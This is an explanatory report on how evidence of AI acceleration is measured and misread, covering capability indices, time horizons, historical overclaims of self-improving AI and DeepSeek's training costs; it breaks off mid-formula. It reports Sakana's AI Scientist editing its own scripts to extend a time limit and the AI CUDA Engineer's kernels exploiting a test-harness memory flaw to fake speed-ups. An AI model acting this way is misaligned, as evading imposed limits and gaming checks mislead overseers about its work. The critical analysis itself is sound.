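# False alarms, measurement artifacts and gamed indicators of AI acceleration

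## What acceleration means and how evidence for it can mislead

AI acceleration means a rise in the rate of AI progress, whatever the cause. The possible cause that draws the most interest is AI companies' growing use of AI in their own research and engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 AI was generating half of the new code at Google, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research yields better AI, progress could become self-reinforcing.

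Nobody can observe such a loop directly. Outsiders infer it from test scores, company statements and share prices. People inside the companies see more, but they also rely on proxies, and each proxy can mislead in a different way.

### Three claims that sound alike

"AI is improving", "AI is improving faster than before" and "AI is improving faster because AI does the research" are different claims that need quite different evidence, but people often treat them as one.

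Showing improvement takes two measurements, but showing acceleration takes at least three, because an observer has to compare two rates. That comparison also magnifies the noise in the measurements. If three evenly spaced scores each carry an independent error of one point, the gain between two of them has a typical error of 1.4 points, and the difference between successive gains has an error of 2.4. To show AI-driven feedback, an observer needs an estimate of how fast the same people would have progressed without AI's help, which no series of scores contains.

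Two analyses from April 2026 found acceleration but did not find feedback. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The trend for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, was two to three times as steep as for earlier models. A change in how developers trained and ran their models is enough to explain the steeper trend.

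Anthropic found a similar bend in its own data while assessing its model Claude Mythos Preview. The rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains and concluded that they had made the advances without significant AI help. It conceded that it could not substantiate this publicly, so outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence of AI-driven feedback. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarised the finding as a doubling of pace, with about 80% of the speed-up tentatively attributed to AI.

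Feedback also comes in degrees, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies help to produce their own successors. The paper reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI alone keeps progress speeding up, with no growth in researchers or computing power. This requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further discovery by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect of old methods on new ones and the indirect effect through more capable AI. On the paper's rough calibration, one extra point on a widely used capability index (the ECI, explained below) would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, and think it is rising. So AI can speed up research even while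 the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration without more researchers and computing power.

### Effective compute

AI progress has two broad inputs. Training compute, *C*, is the amount of computation a developer spends on training a model. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is how much the developer gets out of each unit of it, through better methods and better data. Their product is effective compute:

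E = C × A

A developer that doubles *A* without buying a single chip can train a model that would previously have needed twice the compute. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add in logarithms:

growth of log E = growth of log C + growth of log A

If compute grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 12× a year, or 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 powers of ten. Doubling that pace gives 2.16 powers of ten, or 144× a year. This could happen if compute grew 48× with efficiency still growing 3×, if efficiency grew 36× with compute still growing 4×, or through any number of mixtures. Someone who knows only *E* cannot tell which happened. Even someone who had confirmed a jump in *A* would not know the cause, since the company may have hired more researchers, bought better data, copied a rival's technique or handed the work to AI.

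In practice, the growth rates are uncertain. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though spending covers more than training. For efficiency, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. If compute grows 4× a year, that range implies that effective compute grows 8× to 200× a year, or 0.9 to 2.3 powers of ten. The uncertainty about the pace in any one year is therefore larger than the doubling of pace an observer would hope to detect. A method that erred by the same factor every year would still reveal a doubling, but there is little reason to expect the error to stay constant.

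*C* and *A* are also not really separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments in which some efficiency gains grew with the scale of training. Epoch AI's article gives the example of the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who only buys more chips therefore gets a larger efficiency gain from the Transformer, which was invented in 2017, and a careless analyst would count that as algorithmic progress even if nobody invented anything that year.

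### From test scores to ability

Developers seldom publish *C* or *A*, so most public evidence starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Raw scores make a poor ruler. Statisticians who design exams solved a similar problem with item response theory, which links a person's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of success through an S-shaped logistic curve:

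p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

Here θ is ability, *d* is difficulty and *k* sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this curve to many models and many benchmarks at once. A fitting procedure finds the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best account for all the scores together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. For a model's expected score to rise from 20% to 80%, its ECI must increase by about 35 points on WeirdML, which has the shallower slope, and by about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper one.

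The S shape can make steady progress look like acceleration. If ability rises at a steady pace from 130 to 160 ECI points, five points at a time, the expected ARC-AGI scores are about 4%, 10%, 25%, 48%, 72%, 88% and 95%. The successive gains are 6, 15, 23, 24, 16 and 7 percentage points, so a plot of the scores would show progress speeding up and then slowing down.

The ECI corrects for this, but it relies on some strong assumptions. Two of them are that a single number can sum up a model's ability and that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where modelling choices fix the intervals and a 15-point step need not mean the same thing at the top and the bottom.

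Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses the same method on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure its newest model's ability precisely.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took difficulty from outside the AI data altogether. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on each task and used the same curve with human working time in place of a fitted difficulty:

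p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR researcher David Rein gave examples of task lengths in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Guessing which file holds a password takes seconds, writing a script to process a small data table takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled components takes about eight hours.

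Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), with a doubling every 207 days. On this logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time is steady progress, and acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. A model also does not reliably complete every task shorter than its horizon. Horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter, so a model with a 110-minute horizon should complete about 80% of 22-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric, about 20% of nine-hour tasks.

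However, the time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A generation of models that moved through the easier range would appear to improve suddenly.

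The two measures agree well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicted the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability scores with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By Epoch AI's estimate, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. But a bend in both may not be two independent pieces of evidence. According to the forum essay, the speed-up both showed in 2024 may come from a shared measurement artefact. This objection has merit because both measures rely heavily on tasks that software can mark automatically, which are also the tasks that developers find easiest to train for.

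### True alarms, false alarms and silence

An indicator may or may not suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, and it may or may not be right.

| | AI is speeding up its own development | It is not, or far less than the indicator suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator shows a speed-up from AI | True alarm | False alarm |
| Indicator shows nothing unusual | Missed signal | Correct quiet |

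Better instruments would not entirely remove the two kinds of mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the strength of the loop as a ratio, R = χa/σ, where *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that increase that carries over into the next model, and σ is how quickly the remaining problems get harder. When R is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation to the next. The ratio does not include the overall research budget, so in this model a surge in spending can produce very rapid progress without any compounding.

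Compounding can also start too slowly to notice. Suppose R = 1.1, improvements take half a year to feed back, and problems get harder fast enough to cut research productivity by about 60% a year if nothing offset them. Burtsev's formula then implies that a small extra gain takes about eleven years to double, so a year of benchmark results would not reveal it. Burtsev concludes that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and recommends estimating the components of the ratio across several model generations.

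How persuasive an alarm should be depends on how likely feedback was beforehand. An indicator might go off in 80% of the years with real feedback and 20% of the years without it. If feedback is real in one year out of ten, a century would contain 8 true alarms and 18 false ones, so an alarm would be right 31% of the time. If feedback is real in half of all years, the same alarm would be right 80% of the time. Feedback was less likely in 2019 than it is now, so the same bend in a chart deserved more suspicion then.

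The errors have familiar sources. Test questions or answers can leak into training data (contamination), so a model recalls what it should have worked out. Scores can come so close to the maximum that further progress barely moves them (saturation). On the ARC-AGI curve, for example, going from 165 to 170 ECI points adds only about one percentage point. Testers can underestimate a model by giving it poor prompts, poor tools or too small a computing budget (failure of elicitation). A new training method can raise performance once, but a line drawn through the jump makes it look like a permanently higher rate of progress. Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out weak ones. They can also tune a model to a test, and models can exploit the scoring. This is one reason a measure becomes less reliable once people judge developers by it (Goodhart's law).

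Several measurement errors can act at once, some raising a score and others lowering it. Suppose leaked answers raise a model's score by four points and a poor test set-up lowers it by four, so the score is right by accident. If the testers then fix the set-up but not the leak, the next model will score four points higher without being any better.

### Measuring the automation itself

One response is to look at who or what is doing the research instead of relying on outputs. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, in four groups, for the automation of AI research and development.

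| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI subverts research |
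| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance; distribution of compute use; computing's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

The fall in required compute directly measures progress in *A*, and several of the other signs are evidence about its cause. If efficiency rises while headcount falls and a growing share of compute goes to running AI inside the company, feedback is a more plausible explanation than it would be if we knew only that efficiency had risen. Each sign is ambiguous by itself. For example, a company may also cut staff to save money.

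Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and they want observers to use the metrics together so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. That works only where the weaknesses differ. They acknowledge that trials comparing people with AI have many of the same flaws as the benchmarks they use, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Headcounts and compute records have different flaws, so they are a better check, but the companies hold that data internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a snapshot of the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. It also includes a plan to give outside evaluators the access they need to monitor such figures themselves.

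## Premature claims that AI had begun to build itself, 2017 to 2025

Between 2017 and 2025, journalists, companies and researchers announced several times that AI had started to create or improve itself. Nearly every announcement was based on a real experiment, and some of the experiments were good. The mistakes were usually in what people concluded from the results.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots (2017)

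In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook and Georgia Tech wanted to teach chatbots to bargain. They gave two programs a shared pool of five to seven books, hats and balls to split by exchanging messages. Each program had its own hidden values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 bargaining sessions between people. They then had it bargain with a fixed copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won, a method called reinforcement learning (RL).

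That reward did not require English, and when the researchers updated both programs at once, the messages drifted away from human language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly that the sender would take three items and leave the rest. Lewis and colleagues had reported the drift in their paper, along with their remedy, which was to keep one program fixed and add a round of imitation training after every four rounds of RL.

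At the end of July, The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected other headlines, including one from an Australian broadcaster that called the affair an "artificial intelligence emergency". Facebook had not shut the project down. According to Kahn, the researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, while The Register described the change as a bug fix. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces how the story grew as outlets repeated it. One of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, objected publicly on 31 July, but Facebook issued no statement.

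The press had mistaken a change in behaviour for a gain in ability. The strongest negotiator beat the plain imitation model by 8.3 points to 4.2, but it beat people by only 4.6 to 4.2. It closed a deal in 57% of its sessions with people, compared with 76% for the imitation model. Pairs of people averaged 6.0 points each. Private codes were not new either. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that they were a "very general phenomenon" among programs trained together. The bots did no AI research, so even a rich new language would not have been evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

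Kahn retold the story because something similar had just happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some posts appeared to ask for private channels that humans could not read. A researcher who traced the three most viral screenshots found that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist.

### Google's AutoML and NASNet (2017)

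Google's claim was more relevant to self-improvement because designing neural networks is part of an AI researcher's job. *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017) introduced AutoML, in which a "controller" network proposes a design for a "child" network. The system trains and tests the child, uses the score to adjust the controller, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting designs matched those of human experts on two small datasets.

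Six months later the team applied the method to ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. The new network, NASNet, scored 82.7%. According to Google's announcement, *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (2017), this was 1.2 percentage points higher than any published result and matched the best unpublished one, with about half the computation.

The New York Times headlined its article *Building A.I. that can build A.I* (Cade Metz, 2017), though the article described only partly removing humans from the work. Other outlets were less careful. ScienceAlert reported that an AI had created a "child" that outperformed all its human-made counterparts, and described an object-detection accuracy score as a gain in efficiency. Catwell (2017), in *Google’s AutoML AI is better than Humans are at Creating AIs*, wrote that AutoML built "superior versions of itself".

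AutoML did not build itself, because it produced image classifiers, which cannot design networks. Nothing it made could replace or improve the controller that designed them.

People had also settled most of the design beforehand. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) fixed the overall layout of the network and listed 13 permitted operations from the existing literature. The controller made 50 choices to fill in two small building blocks. The researchers then decided how many times to stack the blocks and how wide to make them.

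A training trick devised by people also contributed to NASNet's record. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the best NASNet had an error rate of 2.40%, against 2.56% for the previous record holder, a network designed by people. Both were trained with "cutout", which hides patches of the training images. Without cutout, the human-designed network did slightly better, with an error rate of 2.86% against NASNet's 2.97%.

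Zoph and colleagues tested how much the controller contributed by making the same choices at random, and the results were only slightly worse. They called random search "a difficult baseline to beat" and took its performance as a sign that they had constructed the set of possible designs well. ScienceAlert's article left this comparison out.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran a random search that abandoned weak candidates early. It reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading architecture-search method. A newer method, DARTS, did better than this random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers from major conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

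Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even simpler baseline. They drew designs at random from each method's own set of options, trained them in the same way as the designs the method had found, and calculated the relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (accuracy of found designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs

Across eight methods and five datasets, the automated search did worse than picking at random in 13 of 40 results. Its best gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, whereas switching from the simplest training procedure to the most elaborate gained more than 3. People had devised those procedures, so human work contributed at least four times as much improvement as the search did.

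Chance also affected the rankings. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 designs from a different random starting point, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48. If a search tries many designs and reports the best one, the result will therefore depend partly on luck.

These studies did not show that NASNet was a bad network or that its controller was useless. Yang and colleagues tested only methods that needed less than four days on one graphics processor (GPU), whereas NASNet's search had used 500 GPUs for four days. But the advice to compare with random search has lasted. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as a strong baseline that often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget.

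### The Q* rumours (2023)

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then cited two anonymous sources who said that staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source said that a project called Q* could solve some mathematical problems at grade-school level, given vast computing resources. Some people at OpenAI reportedly thought it could be a breakthrough towards AI that surpasses humans at most economically valuable work.

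Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking said that the board had received no such letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

Much of the likely background to Q* was already public. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* describes earlier OpenAI work in which one model generated answers to maths problems and another checked them. With a checker, a small model did about as well as one 30 times its size. In May 2023 OpenAI published a version that checked each step of an answer.

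TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that Q*, later renamed Strawberry, combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computing time for each answer, and that it led directly to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in the autumn of 2024. The combination was new, though each part of it already existed.

The rumours pointed to a real acceleration, the steeper trend that came with reasoning models, and anyone who dismissed them because the letter was doubtful missed it. But they were poor evidence of AI-driven feedback. OpenAI's researchers developed the method, and Reuters mentioned AI doing scientific work only as something a team hoped its models would eventually do.

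### Sakana's AI Scientist (2024)

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, worked with academic partners to try to automate machine-learning research. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented their system, in which language models propose an idea, write the code, run the experiments, write a paper and review it. Sakana announced the "beginning of a new era in scientific discovery" and put the cost at about $15 a paper.

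*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces changes that an AI system made to its own execution scripts. The developers had set a time limit for each experiment but allowed the system to edit the experiment code. When a run took too long, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. This was a real failure of containment, but the system changed only a setting in a script. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the edit did not improve the system's later ideas.

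Outside testing came half a year after the launch. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors and that the system presented well-known techniques as new ideas. It also noted that the most favourable reviewers had relied on Sakana's own information and never run the system.

In 2025 a second version passed a form of peer review. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that people chose the topic and picked the most promising papers, and that Sakana submitted three to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The organisers accepted one, which Sakana withdrew as planned. Sakana acknowledged that none of the three met its own standard for the main conference.

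Workshops of this kind accept 60–70% of submissions. If each paper had independently had that chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been 94–97%. The result is therefore decent evidence that the system could write a passable workshop paper once people had filtered its output, which was new. It is weak evidence about whether the system could speed up AI research, because that depends on whether other researchers can use what it finds.

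A paper on the system appeared in Nature in March 2026. According to an editorial in The Point, peer review led the authors to say more about the system's weaknesses and tone down their claims about automation.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer (2025)

In February 2025 Sakana announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that perform single mathematical operations on Nvidia's GPUs. Training a model involves running these kernels an enormous number of times, so faster ones save time and money. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, the standard software.

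The system worked by evolution. A language model wrote many versions of a kernel, a test program checked and timed them, and the fastest correct versions served as the starting point for the next round. Everything depended on the test program, which had a flaw that some kernels exploited:

1. The test program ran the standard PyTorch version and stored the correct answer in the GPU's memory.
2. It then ran the new kernel, which needed a block of memory for its own answer.
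3. The kernel received a block that still held the correct answer from the earlier run.
4. The kernel did little or none of the calculation and left the block as it was.
5. The test program compared the two answers, found that they matched and recorded a very short running time.

The evolutionary search then favoured such kernels, because a program that skips the work runs faster than one that does it. A single such kernel can also distort the average speed-up. If nine kernels run at their original speed and a tenth appears to run 100 times faster, the average is 10.9×, even though no kernel has improved.

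Outsiders found the problem within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the error to a bug in the code. Sakana apologised, confirmed the memory exploit, said the system had found other loopholes, and tightened its tests. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* includes the company's statement. Such exploits, known as reward hacking, are common enough that *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* could study them across thousands of attempts by agents built on three leading models.

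The TechCrunch article also described the claim as being about training models up to 100 times faster, which would not have followed even if every kernel had been sound. If a kernel accounts for 5% of training time, making it 100 times faster speeds up training as a whole by only about 5%, because the other 95% takes as long as before.

### ASI-Arch, Altman and Zuckerberg (mid-2025)

In July 2025 Liu, Nan and colleagues returned to architecture search with *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016 with moves that surprised experts. Their system, ASI-Arch, used language models to propose new designs, write the code and analyse the results. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU hours. They reported that 106 of its designs beat the best human designs of the same type, an alternative to the standard Transformer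 that needs less computation. They called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of "artificial superintelligence for AI research".

The system had more freedom than AutoML because it could write new code instead of choosing from a list of operations. But people still chose the type of network, the small scale of the tests and the scoring. The paper compared the winning designs with human-designed models, so it is unclear how many winners a random or simpler search would have found in the same 20,000 hours. Picking the highest scores also favors lucky designs, which is a bigger problem here than it was in 2017. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the best would still score about 3.4 standard deviations above the average.

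The paper also announced a "scaling law for scientific discovery" because the number of winning designs rose in a straight line with computing time. Any search with a steady success rate produces a straight line. Here, about 6% of experiments succeeded, or one success for every 190 GPU hours. If the system had been getting better at research, the line would have curved upwards.

That summer two chief executives made broader claims. In June Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He qualified this in the same essay by describing AI's help with AI research as a "larval" form of self-improvement, distinct from a system that rewrites its own code without people. He also mentioned scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive. In July Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company had begun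 to see "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, and he called the improvement slow but undeniable. The memo contained no measurements, so outsiders could not check the claim.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes Altman's line as an example of near-religious rhetoric and objects that the data behind such stories are "highly interpreted and contested". The objection is fair, but Lindsay also puts the chance of artificial general intelligence appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, and contested data cannot justify that much confidence either.

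### A real but small contribution: AlphaEvolve (2025)

Google DeepMind published a much better-supported case in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described AlphaEvolve, in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones go into the next round. AlphaEvolve's method is similar to the AI CUDA Engineer's, and one of its tasks was also to speed up a kernel, in this case one used to train Gemini.

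The new kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23), so an overall saving of 1% implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

Here the loop did close, since Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training, but the effect was small. Cutting training time by 1% is like having 1% more compute, which is worth about a day and a half of progress if effective compute grows 12× a year, as in the previous section's example. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each turn of the loop took months.

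### Recurring errors

Several of the systems described as self-improving were searching within limits that people had set. Self-improvement requires that the output of one round make the system better at the next. AutoML's classifiers could not design networks, the AI Scientist's papers did not change the models that wrote them, and nobody ran ASI-Arch on the architectures it found. AlphaEvolve did meet this requirement, but the gain was small, a cut of about 1% in the training time of Gemini, the model family it runs on.

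Missing baselines made the searches look more powerful than they were. Without a random search or a human team on the same budget for comparison, readers credit the AI with gains from computing power, training tricks and the choice of options. Press summaries also left out the researchers' caveats. Zoph and colleagues had reported how well random search did, and Lewis and colleagues had explained why their bots drifted from English.

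Independent reruns usually came after the headlines, and the delay depended on what the developers had released. Outsiders corrected the CUDA claim within days because they could run the kernels. The AI Scientist's code was also public, but testing a whole research process took six months. The comparisons that qualified the claims about architecture search came in 2019, more than a year after NASNet. The public could not assess Q* until OpenAI released a product.

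### Why the record does not refute later claims

For most of these years AI contributed very little to AI research, so almost any claim that it had begun to build itself was bound to be false, however good the evidence looked. The failure of these claims is therefore little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. From this period we can learn how readily people raise the alarm when AI is not speeding up its own development, but almost nothing about how they behave when it is contributing to that development.

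Suppose that in nine years out of ten somebody announces that AI is improving itself, whether or not it is. A new announcement is then no evidence either way. If self-improvement was 30% likely before the announcement, it is still 30% likely afterwards, and lowering the figure to 5% because earlier announcements were wrong is also a mistake.

The particular errors do not necessarily carry over to other claims either. A bug in Sakana's test program is a reason to inspect other test programs, but not to doubt results that don't depend on one. AlphaEvolve appeared three months after the AI CUDA Engineer, used a similar method and also claimed faster kernels. Google was already using its kernel to train Gemini, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the claim as hype.

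## Markets and press: the DeepSeek shock and swings of opinion

Investors and journalists react to news about AI's progress, and other people then treat the reaction as evidence. The most dramatic case came in January 2025, when many people concluded that AI had suddenly become far cheaper to build because the Chinese company DeepSeek had put the cost of training a strong model at $5.6 million. The figure was probably accurate, but most of the comparisons people made with it were unsound.

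### What the $5.58 million covered

DeepSeek published the figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained V3, a large language model, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the total hours the chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

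| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and RL) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Directly below the total, DeepSeek warns that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs to test designs, algorithms and data. The table also has no line for the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate during post-training.

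The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are plausible, although some researchers suspected the company of hiding chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below the reported number. The final training runs of other models fall in the same range. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 1.4 million, costing $2.75 million, for Olmo 3.1, a smaller open model.

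*Olmo 3* (2025) cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of the usual practice of giving a single dollar figure, and reports elapsed time instead. Olmo's developers had to run multiple experiments to find good settings for RL and tested the model repeatedly between stages, and pretraining hours don't include this work.

### The $294,000 figure for R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it built by training V3 further, mainly with RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) at first gave no cost, but the version published in Nature that September gave a total of $294,000. The total included $202,000 for training R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Training R1 itself on the same number of chips took about 80 hours and cost $82,000, and preparing data for fine-tuning cost $10,000.

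All of this work started from a finished V3. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out, the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model:

$5.576 million + $0.294 million = $5.870 million

Even this sum leaves out the pilot experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

Some coverage treated the $294,000 as the whole cost. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* set it beside Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training foundational models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That comparison makes DeepSeek's model look at least 340 times cheaper, but the ratio is 17 when the cost of the base model is included. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* opened with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a new model could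 one day cost $100 billion, and called it "completely shot down". Amodei was talking about much larger future models, so the cost of a 2025 model cannot refute his prediction.

The low price of the RL stage was informative, however. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems and R1 solved 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had doubled the score with about 5% more computation. RL for reasoning was new, and developers had spent so little on it that small increases still produced large gains. For a while, several companies could therefore catch up with o1 cheaply.

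### The market reaction of 27 January 2025

V3's cost had been public for a month when the market reacted. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its value (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

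Kahn doubted that conclusion, but the article repeated two of the misunderstandings behind it. It compared the chips that DeepSeek had mentioned, including those used to train V3, with the 100,000 in a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. For V3, this compared a single training run with a company's entire cluster. The article also described R1 as small enough to run on a laptop, but R1 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), far too many for a laptop. The versions that fit on one are separate, much smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output.

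In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated spending across the whole company. They concluded that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, that its total investment in servers was about $1.6 billion, and that it had access to around 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H800. They compared the $6 million headline figure to quoting the price of one part as the price of the finished product.

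At $2 an hour, 50,000 chips would cost about $876 million a year to rent, so V3's final run would have used about 0.6% of a year's capacity. But $500 million is not the "true cost" of V3 either, because the same chips also served DeepSeek's users, its other models and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company. The estimate also comes from outsiders. Amodei also mentions 50,000 chips, but he relied on SemiAnalysis, so his figure is not independent confirmation.

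### Was V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the $6 million figure and argued that it was unremarkable. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, rather than the billions that people were quoting. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be weaker than the leading American models by the equivalent of about a factor of two in training cost. A model that cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier would therefore have been on trend.

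The argument can be written as a formula:

expected cost = C₀ / (gᵗ × q)

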